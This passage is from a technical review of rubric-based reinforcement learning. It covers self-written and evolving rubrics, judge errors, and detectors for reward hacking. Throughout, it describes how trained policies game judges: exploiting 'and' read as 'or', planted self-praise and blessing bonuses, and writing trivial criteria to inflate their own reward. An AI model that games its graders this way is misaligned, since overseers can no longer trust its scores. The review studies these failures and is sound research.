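Before training, o3-mini wrote the table's synthetic criteria. Human-written criteria did better on seven of the nine measures. Their largest lead was on general prompts, where a judge preferred the trained model to the original 62.2% of the time with human criteria and 52.8% with synthetic ones. Synthetic criteria were ahead by 0.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.4 points on GPQA. Human criteria had a built-in advantage on two of the seven measures they led, because those tests consisted of criteria written by the same kind of annotators.

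Generated rubrics also reward different things from rubrics written by experts. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed answers to meet or fail one generated criterion at a time. No expert criterion changed in the same direction in 82–87% of cases when an answer was changed to meet a criterion it had failed, and in 47–57% of cases when it was changed to fail one it had met. Most improvements under the generated rubrics therefore earned no credit under the experts' rubrics. Some may be worthwhile things that the experts left out, but a developer can't assume so.

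### Rules against new hacks

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long answers with citations. For most questions, a language model first wrote permanent criteria from the results of a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 read each group of answers, along with the sources the model had found, and added as many as five criteria. These either rewarded strengths that the rubric had missed or penalised faults.

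GPT-4.1 can add negative criteria in response to reward hacking as it appears. If the policy copies passages word for word so that its citations match their sources, GPT-4.1 can add a rule against copying. Shao and colleagues also ran a small experiment with one question, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before answering). The only starting criterion was that the answer mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey, which the criterion did not forbid. GPT-4.1 wrote rules against code, and it became rarer than in a run that kept the single criterion.

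To keep the list from growing, the program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by how widely their scores vary and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. This selects the criteria with the most influence on training, whether or not they are right. By the calculation above, a false criterion can do the most harm when it splits the answers evenly, and such a criterion is also among the most likely to be kept.

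The program also deletes rules that succeed. Once no answer contains code, all answers score the same on the rule against code, so the program deletes it. If code returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. The program would also delete the rule if every answer contained code, but the rule couldn't influence training in that case anyway, because GRPO only compares answers within a group.

Shao and colleagues used a model with web search to check the factual claims in the criteria, which would help with mistakes like the one about limewater. Of the claims the model could verify, 94% were true in criteria written without a search, 97% in the initial search-based criteria and 100% in those added during training. They didn't use this check to filter criteria during training. It also doesn't test whether a criterion deserves a reward, since a true claim can still be irrelevant to the question.

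The added criteria improved average performance by up to 2 points over the permanent ones alone. Training as a whole raised the model's average from 53.9 to 65.6 on a slightly larger set of tests, so most of the improvement had other causes. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on four tests of social understanding, such as judging whether a speaker is joking. Averaged over three runs, the method's scores were between 0.3 points below and 0.7 points above those of fixed rubrics. Added criteria may help more when the model retrieves new information from the web, as it did in the original study.

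### Testing a criterion before it counts

In both OnlineRubrics and *DR Tulu*, a new criterion affects training in the same step that a model writes it. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead build the whole rubric before training and test each candidate criterion first. They worry about plausible criteria that add nothing. If a rubric for a question about Australia's capital has one criterion for the right city and two for style, a stylish wrong answer can outscore a plain "Canberra".

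The test uses two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a language model writes an answer that meets the candidate criterion, then edits it as little as possible to make it fail. For the second, it writes the best answer it can that fails the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The system adds the criterion only if a comparison model prefers the answer that meets the criterion in each pair.

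Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for both pairs with a multiple-choice question on which number is prime. The candidate criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. Editing a good answer to break this criterion removes all its reasoning and leaves only the letter, so the original wins the comparison. But an answer written from scratch can reach 29 in one step, as the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this step in two makes the answer no better, so the system rejects the criterion.

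In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a plausible but harmful criterion in rubrics from three public tests, then asked two models to choose between the original and altered rubrics. When the models read only the rubrics, they chose correctly in 15–72% of cases, and in at most 40% for five of the six combinations of model and test. That rose to 65–91% when they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. An extra criterion apparently makes a rubric look more thorough, even when it makes the answers worse. The experiment didn't test people, who might read rubrics more critically than these models did.

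Testing the rubrics also improved the trained policies. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that started with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 29.1%. Training raised the win rate to 31.9% with rubrics that a language model wrote directly and to 38.5% with tested rubrics. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding win rates were 40.2%, 42.2% and 44.0%.

This test checks whether a criterion's true weight is above zero, so it screens for false criteria and criteria with the wrong sign. It doesn't estimate the size of the weight, and Yang and colleagues weighted every criterion equally. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed the criteria, wrote the answers and compared them. If it wrongly treats limewater as a test for carbon dioxide alone, it will probably choose the answer with that error in both pairs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison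 model may misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code.

### Whether anyone approved the criteria

People wrote the starting rubrics for OnlineRubrics, and a person could read every criterion that any of the three systems produced. But none of the systems has a person approve an added criterion before it takes effect. In *Rubrics on Trial* a model approves added criteria, and the other two systems have no approval step.

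OnlineRubrics made three passes over 3,364 training prompts and added about eight criteria per prompt on each pass. That comes to roughly 80,000 added criteria, compared with 49,082 in the human-written rubrics for the same prompts. Approving them one at a time would have been a large job. A developer could have paused training to review a sample, or had people approve general types of criteria in advance. Rezaei and colleagues did group the added criteria into themes, but only to analyze the results.

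A reviewer would need a record of every version of the rubric and when it was in force, not just the final version. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising its criteria as the policy changes. It altered between 30% and 61% of them, depending on the task. A new policy trained with only the final rubric achieved just 5.0% of the full method's gain in one comparison and 20.7% in another, so the earlier versions had evidently contributed much of it.

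## Rubrics written by the model being trained

OnlineRubrics and *DR Tulu* use one model to answer and another to write criteria. Several systems from 2026 use the model being trained for both, so developers don't need a stronger model to write rubrics, and the criteria can change as the answers improve. The obvious risk is that the model will write criteria that are easy to meet.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, have a model write a rubric before each answer, so that the rubric also works as a plan. They started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, and first trained it to imitate rubrics and answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for 5,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning on 27,000 other prompts, with this reward:

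reward = 0.3 × reference score + 0.5 × own score + 0.2 × format score

The reference score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets in a rubric supplied with the prompt. (Yu and colleagues call these rubrics "golden", but they come from OpenRubrics, a dataset of automatically generated rubrics.) The own score is the same share for the rubric the model has just written. The format score is 1 for a rubric with ten criteria and falls by 0.2 for each criterion above or below ten. The judge is a separate model that this training does not change.

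### Ten trivial criteria

Suppose the model gets the question about chest pain and writes ten criteria such as "is in English", "mentions the chest" and "contains a full sentence". Almost any answer meets all ten. The score on the model's own rubric and the format score are both 1, and together they contribute 0.7 to the total. If the answer also meets 60% of the reference rubric, the total is 0.88.

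In another attempt, the model writes ten demanding criteria and a better answer. This answer meets 80% of the reference rubric but only 70% of the model's own, so the total is 0.24 + 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.79. Training therefore favours the trivial rubric and the worse answer.

Yu and colleagues added the format score to stop the model from writing only a few easy criteria, but it measures the number of criteria, not their difficulty. They also wrongly assume that if an answer's scores on the model's rubric and the reference rubric both rise, the model's rubric must be getting closer to the reference. An answer that meets ten trivial criteria written by the model and the whole reference rubric gets the maximum reward of 1, even if the two rubrics have nothing in common.

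The reference rubric puts some indirect pressure on the model's rubric, because a good plan can lead to a better answer. But with these weights, replacing easy criteria with hard ones raises the combined score only if the reference score rises by at least 1.7 points for each point the model loses on its own rubric.

The model did not fully exploit this loophole. After training with the full reward, its answers scored 69% and 78% against its own rubrics on two tests, whereas trivial criteria would have given nearly 100%. It had learned to write reasonable rubrics from Gemini, and the reinforcement learning lasted only about 90 steps. When Yu and colleagues removed the reward for the number of criteria, the model wrote fewer and broader ones. For a request to describe an artwork, it wrote two criteria with a satisfaction rate of 27%, compared with 13 criteria and a rate of 81% when the number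 was rewarded.

### Worse rubrics, better scores

Yu and colleagues measured rubric quality by having another model use the rubrics to judge answers in RewardBench 2. The table compares the results with the trained model's own performance. The instruction tests are IFEval, IFBench and InfoBench. EvalAgent consists of open-ended tasks with expert-level criteria drawn from the web.

| Scores used in training | Judging accuracy with the model's rubrics | Instruction tests | EvalAgent |
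|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.3 | 46.2 | 28.8 |
| Reference only | 74.6 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Own only | 68.1 | 57.2 | 43.0 |
| Both | 73.6 | 57.9 | 50.1 |

The usual method, in which a model reasons freely and trains on reference rubrics alone, averaged 54.0 on the instruction tests. Having the model write its own rubric before answering, then training it on its scores against both that rubric and the reference, raised the average by 3.87 points. Writing the rubric first accounts for 2.8 of those points, since the model gained that much when trained on the reference score alone. Rewarding the model for meeting its own rubric added the other 1.1.

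The model's own rubrics alone slightly outperformed reference rubrics alone on these tests, and with a 4-billion-parameter model the lead was 3.7 points on two of them. The tests probably suit self-written rubrics because the prompts often spell out requirements that the model can copy into its rubric. On three more open-ended tests, own rubrics alone did worse on two, including EvalAgent. The "own only" model also had outside help from Gemini's examples and a judge trained on OpenRubrics data.

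The model trained only on its own score wrote worse rubrics for judging than the original model. Yu and colleagues suggest that its rubrics had become cues for its own writing instead of general standards. That may be harmless if the rubric is only used as a plan, but it is a problem if a developer reads the rubric to find out what a good answer should contain.

A direct comparison on EvalAgent also contradicts the assumption that the model's rubrics come to match the reference criteria. The rubrics covered only 44% of those criteria after the model was trained with both scores, and 41% after it was trained with its own score alone.

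Most of the improvement in how closely answers followed the model's rubric did not depend on the own score, although Yu and colleagues credit that score with the effect. Agreement between answer and rubric rose by an average of 14.1 points when they trained with both scores, and by 12.4 points with the reference score alone.

### Rewarding the rubric itself

*Think-with-Rubrics* doesn't directly reward a rubric for being a good standard. Five other systems do try to reward useful criteria.

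Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, use one 8-billion-parameter model for both roles and train each role for 50 steps at a time. A frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers. To train the rubric writer, the program takes two answers to a question and treats one as better:

rubric reward = 0.7 × (judge's score for better answer − judge's score for worse answer) + 0.3 × format score

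The format score is 1 if the rubric follows a set layout and 0 otherwise. A valid rubric that leads the judge to score the answers 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Nobody labels which answer is better. One way the program forms a pair is to match a current answer with one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, assuming that training has improved the model since. The trained model averaged 69.3 on twelve tests, compared with 66.7 when trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 59.7 when trained on a conventional reward model.

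*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write both answers and rubrics. For each question, the model writes eight answers, reads them and then writes four candidate rubrics. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria that are false, redundant or otherwise invalid, and a larger frozen model grades the answers. A rubric earns reward for the share of its criteria that pass the validity check, the share that separate the answers, and the agreement between its scores and those of the other three rubrics. Criteria from the rubric with the highest agreement join a pool of up to ten for that question.

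One example is a question from a diabetic about storing insulin. The base rubric, which the untrained model wrote, rewards the general advice that opened insulin keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature. After reading the answers, the model added a criterion for giving different storage periods for different products, since some last up to 56 days. It also added criteria about rolling cloudy insulin instead of shaking it, following the instructions for insulin pens and checking the package insert. The program scales the base rubric and the new criteria separately, so a long list of additions does not reduce the base rubric's weight. But the additions can still change the reward by as much as the base rubric can.

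Ding and colleagues built EvoRubrics, a different system despite the name. It adds two small sets of trainable weights to one model, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. The rubric reward has four equal parts:

- how widely the rubric spreads the answers' scores;
- how much its criteria differ from one another;
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric;
- how much answers improve on the reference rubric after the model revises them using the new one.

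*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system with two trainable copies of the same model. One copy answers each prompt eight times, and the other reads the answers and writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 5. The rubric earns reward for separating those eight answers and for correctly ordering another set that the rubric writer never sees. This second set comes from a public dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt.

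Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, tested switching roles on a fixed schedule, as EvoLM does. All the answers to a prompt received the same score for 32% of prompts at step 200 and 44% at step 1,000, and the policy learns nothing from those prompts. Their system, RACE, leaves out prompts whose answers get nearly the same score. If the answers themselves differ, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and later trains the model to write rubrics that separate them. RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM.

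| System | What earns reward for a rubric | What happens to old criteria | What the model cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-with-Rubrics | About ten criteria, and an answer that meets them | New rubric for each answer | Reference rubrics, judge |
| EvoLM | A higher score for the answer treated as better; valid format | New rubric for each question | Judge, rules for choosing the better answer |
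| EvoRubric | Validity, separating answers, agreement with other rubrics | Deleted when every answer satisfies them, or when they are the oldest in a full pool | Base rubrics, validity checker, grader |
| EvoRubrics | Separating answers, variety, closeness to a reference rubric, helping revision | New rubrics at each step | Reference rubrics, judge |
| DynamicRubric | Separating answers, agreement with ranked answers | New rubric for each group of answers | Ranked answers, judge |
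| RACE | Separating stored answers in the same order as the old rubric | New rubric for each prompt | Judge |

In all six systems, the model proposes and words the criteria and at least influences their weights. Only EvoRubric screens each criterion before it can affect the reward for answers, and an earlier copy of the same model does the screening. None of the six has a person approve the criteria.

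### Separating answers without ranking them

GRPO needs answers with different scores, so it makes sense to reward criteria that separate them. DynamicRubric measures this as

separation = Σ wₖ × pₖ × (1 − pₖ) / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and pₖ is the share of answers that meet it. If four of eight answers to the chest-pain question tell the patient to call an ambulance, a criterion that requires this scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the maximum. A criterion that forbids it also scores 0.25, because the other four answers meet it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* makes the general point that reversing every verdict leaves the separation unchanged while turning the ranking upside down.

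An irrelevant criterion can score equally well. If half the answers happen to have an even number of sentences, a criterion that rewards even numbers also scores 0.25. If one answer in eight recommends a dangerous dose, a criterion against that dose scores 7/8 × 1/8 ≈ 0.11, so this measure ranks a criterion that counts sentences above one that catches a rare and serious mistake. EvoRubric avoids this bias because it gives the same credit to any criterion that splits the answers, however unevenly.

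Something else has to supply the direction, and the systems differ most in what they use. EvoLM compares recent answers with earlier ones, which is circular if training has made the model worse. Suppose the policy has started to open its answers with a compliment. A criterion that rewards a warm opening will perfectly separate the recent answers from the older ones. The policy then gets more reward for compliments, and the next set of pairs appears to confirm the criterion.

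RACE takes the order of the answers from the old rubric's scores. If that rubric gave two answers 0.82 and 0.80, a new rubric that gives them 0.9 and 0.6 earns the full reward of 1. If the second answer was actually better, a new rubric that gives them 0.6 and 0.9 ranks them correctly but earns −1. The old scores were less than 0.025 apart in about 5% of the cases Chen and colleagues examined, so the order in those cases was close to arbitrary.

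Agreement between rubrics is a better check when their errors are independent, but one model writes all four of EvoRubric's candidate rubrics. If that model has wrongly learned that every opened insulin keeps for 28 days, all four may penalise the correct answer for a product that keeps for 56 days. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not establish correctness.

Shared errors matter even more when a criterion contains the answer. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with perimeter 48, EvoLM's trained rubric put 80% of its weight on one criterion, that the answer is 144. That answer is correct, and including it lets a small judge compare numbers instead of checking a proof. Li and colleagues found that criteria with specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3% after training. But if the model gets a value wrong in the rubric, it will probably make the same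 mistake in its answer, and the rubric will reward the mistake. EvoLM's maths results don't show this harm, since it scored about the same as training with GPT-4.1's rubrics. However, all the methods scored around 95%, so the model already knew most of the answers.

### Taking away the outside anchor

An outside anchor is anything that ties a rubric to a standard the model cannot change during training, such as a reference rubric or a set of ranked answers. Experiments on four of the six systems remove an anchor.

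The clearest result is that EvoRubric's validity checker limited the growth of invalid criteria. Three annotators examined the pooled criteria for 20 medical prompts after each pass through the training data. Without the checker, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass to 39% after the fourth, when 30 of the 192 criteria conflicted with medical facts. With the checker, the share rose from 1% to 5%. Before training, the model scored 49.3 on LLMEval-Med, a medical test. After training, it scored 53.8 with the checker and 47.8 without it. The difference on HealthBench was smaller, with scores of 45.1 with the checker and 43.1 without it.

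The checker prevented most of the damage even though it agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of criteria. Errors still rose slowly despite the checker, so they might become a problem in longer training. The experiment also left the grader and base rubrics in place, so it does not show how the system would behave without them.

Another comparison suggests that self-written criteria improved style more than accuracy. On 50 medical prompts, the annotators preferred EvoRubric's answers in 42% of cases and those of a model trained with a separate, untrained rubric writer in 28%. EvoRubric's largest advantages were in conciseness and relevance. On factual correctness, the annotators preferred EvoRubric in 40% of cases and the other model in 38%.

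Ding and colleagues removed the reference rubric from EvoRubrics. This made the reward for helping revision circular, because the rubric that guided the revision also graded it. A criterion such as "Ends with a question" would pass easily, since the model only has to add a question. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The methods in the last three rows all started from the model in the second row.

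| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.6 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 47.8 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 15.8 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 32.5 |
| Own rubrics, no reference | 18.9 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 34.5 |
| Own rubrics with reference | 20.8 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

The training prompts came from HealthBench. The other three tests were RaR-Medicine, which is also medical, MT-Bench, which covers general conversation, and FollowBench, which covers following instructions. Without the reference, the model improved on HealthBench and got worse on the other three. Fixed reference rubrics had a similar effect, so self-written criteria were not the only cause of the decline. Only the combination of changing criteria and a fixed reference improved all four scores over the starting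 point. The gaps on FollowBench are large, even though each result comes from a single run.

Removing the ranked answers from DynamicRubric had a much smaller effect, lowering the average accuracy of its rubrics on six tests from 58.1% to 56.9%. Removing the separation reward instead lowered it to 52.7%. The separation reward doesn't specify which answer should score higher, but a language model that writes criteria for good answers usually gets that right from the start. Ties may also have played a part. Before training, the rubrics picked the better of two answers only 36% of the time on one test, which is worse than guessing and suggests that ties counted as errors. If so, a rubric could improve its accuracy just by producing fewer ties. The experiment measured only the rubrics, so it doesn't show how a policy would change after training on rubrics learned without the ranked answers.

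*Think-with-Rubrics* reports the equivalent experiment in its "own only" row. Compared with training on both scores, dropping the reference score lowered judging accuracy by 5.5 points and the EvalAgent score by 7.1, but lowered scores on the instruction tests by only 0.7. A developer who looked only at the instruction tests would have missed most of the loss.

EvoLM and RACE use no outside labels or reference rubrics, and neither paper's experiments measure how much such an anchor would have helped. Li and colleagues varied the size of EvoLM's judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the policy's average score stayed between 66.5 and 69.3 with no steady trend. The RACE experiments tested which prompts to use and when to switch roles.

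Some evidence suggests that EvoLM's rubrics did not drift away from human standards. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers to HealthBench questions and used physicians' rubrics to decide which answer in each pair was better. EvoLM's rubrics led to the same choice 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the same model before training and 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Guessing would give 50%, so EvoLM's rubrics did better than chance but still often disagreed with the physicians'.

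A model trained with DynamicRubric answers all queries in WeChat Search's AI answering service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, it increased the number of searches, time spent and positive reactions, none of which directly measures whether the answers were correct. The developers can redirect later training by updating the ranked answers, so whoever ranks those answers has considerable influence over the objective without reading or approving any of its criteria.

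## How training exploits written criteria

All six of those systems keep the judge fixed, so the policy cannot change its verdicts. But a fixed judge still makes mistakes, and training rewards any answer it wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a rise in rubric score comes from such mistakes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with a fixed rubric from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the more accurate and much more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rechecked the answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training.

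### The exploitation rate

The exploitation rate covers only criteria that the training judge has begun to credit since the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose an answer about chest pain newly gets credit for telling the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), asking how long the pain has lasted (3) and listing warning signs (2). All three panel models reject the credit for the question about duration, and two reject the credit for warning signs. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

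With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

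The share of newly credited criteria that were credited by mistake may have risen partly because real improvement slowed, even if the policy wasn't getting better at causing mistakes. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the number of wrongly credited criteria was growing too. Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

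Some of the 15–28% in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may be the panel's mistakes, because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel models did on about 3,200 expert verdicts per subject. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower than the panel on the same measure (an average over passes and fails). A judge that looks slightly worse on ordinary answers can become much worse once a policy has trained against it.

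### Same words, different meaning

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria in one sentence, then sorted the explanations into six types. Their descriptions of the types are abstract, so the table illustrates each one with the chest-pain question.

| Mistake | What the criterion requires | What the judge accepts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement missing | Call an ambulance and stop all activity | Call an ambulance | 32.9% |
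| Too few items | Three warning signs | Two warning signs | 3.1% |
| Content inferred but never stated | A question about how long the pain has lasted | A remark that lasting pain is more serious | 17.9% |
| Reason or qualification missing | Why the patient should not drive | "Do not drive" | 16.6% |
| Related concept accepted | Call an ambulance | See a doctor today | 8.3% |
| Right topic, claim not checked | That a heart attack can occur without chest pain | A general paragraph on heart attacks | 21.1% |

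When a judge accepts a related concept in place of the one a criterion names, it changes what the term means in practice. If "see a doctor today" earns the credit for "call an ambulance", the criterion rewards any advice to get medical help. This may hardly matter at first, because most answers that pass do mention an ambulance. Once the policy learns that the milder advice earns as much, the criterion's practical meaning differs noticeably from its written one, and somebody who reviewed only the text would miss the change. They would also miss a judge that reads "and" as "or", which is a much more common error than accepting a related concept.

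GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A better judge apparently makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

### A signal from the policy itself

Consulting three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to a prompt. They then compute how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

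gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without seeing the criteria become more like the ones it would write if it could see them.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

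This measure takes the rubric as its target, so it can't detect bad or missing criteria. It also depends on the policy writing good answers when shown the rubric, which it did. Even before training, the policy earned 0.75 of the available medical score when shown the criteria, while the version trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without them. So the policy could already do most of what the criteria required, and training may largely have taught it to guess them.

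### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric has no term for what got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

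On a scale of 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Under 9% was on criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out. During training, the policy's score on the first kind rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

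The size of the disagreement depends partly on the instructions, because even the judges without a rubric had some criteria. They were instructed to mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong, and to rate conciseness before giving an overall score. The correctness scale counts false claims, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same proportion of errors. Answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but not a larger proportion of them. A patient could still be worse off with five false claims than with two. No people compared the answers, so it is uncertain how many would have shared the judges' preference for the original.

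This matters for systems that write their own criteria, because many of the criteria they add require more content, and a policy can meet each one by writing another paragraph. For the chemist's question, for example, OnlineRubrics added criteria for purification steps and cost analysis.

### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

One remedy keeps the criteria unchanged but varies which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the answers in a group on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

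Randomly leaving out criteria doesn't change which answers earn higher rewards on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of counting, both answers have an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

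GPT-4o-mini judged models of three sizes during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers on outside tests. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
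| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the damage but did not stop it. In science, the largest policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained much less from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each result comes from one run.

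Randomly ignoring criteria works less well when they overlap. If two criteria both reward tidy organisation and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. Ignoring similar criteria together raises that to 50%, and it improved Claude's scores further in both subjects at every model size. A growing rubric will probably need this, since new criteria often repeat old ones in other words.

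The most worrying result for self-expanding rubrics comes from a rival method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. In the medical test it scored 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training, and it had the largest share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that POW3R puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. *DR Tulu* uses a similar measure to decide which added criteria to keep, and several self-written rubrics earn reward for distinguishing between answers. One run of one method can't show that those systems have the same problem, but their developers should check for it.

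### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only the city's name, "Paris, in Asia" gets full marks. The same model, in separate roles, then checks that the flaw is serious and revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and the model, acting as reviewer, judges that the other criteria remain sound. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

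Accuracy at picking the better of two answers, averaged over nine sets of comparisons, was 77.1% with the finished rubrics, 74.0% with the best other method, and 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacking model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

On one set of comparisons, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Most of the repair evidently came from rewording or replacing criteria, so closing gaps doesn't require a much longer list.

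Policies trained with these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. The gains remained after corrections for length and style, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues infer that reward hacking fell, but they did not measure it during training. Since the same model attacks, repairs and reviews, a falsehood it treats as true would probably survive every round.

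Direct attacks suggest that gaps are common. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) uses unanswerable tasks, each with a list of the claims that the evidence permits and prohibits. On 45 of these tasks, dishonest answers exploited at least 36% of each tested model's rubrics, but none of the rubrics that followed the lists of permitted claims. These percentages depend on how the researchers verified the exploits. For one model, changing the verification method moved the rate between 33% and 76%, even with the same rubrics, attacking answers and judge's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' rates similarly depend on their panel.

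### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when hacking begins, which makes it hard to test a detector. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this with CHERRL, a training environment with a known fault:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a planted bonus, which was 1 if an answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a set format. They trained the model with each feature on two sets of prompts, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench prompts, training without any planted bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with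 the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to begin earlier when the exploited feature was already about as common in good answers as in poor ones. On the medical prompts, blessings were about equally common in both, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, and the model didn't start exploiting it until step 460 on one set of prompts and step 478 on the other. If this pattern holds beyond these six runs, policies will first learn the tricks that blend in with good work and that reviewers are least likely to notice.

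Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that finds where hacking begins by comparing answers from different stages of training. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference point in five of six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, but hacking emerged so gradually in that run that any start between steps 301 and 443 was defensible. Simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

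### Siding with the grader

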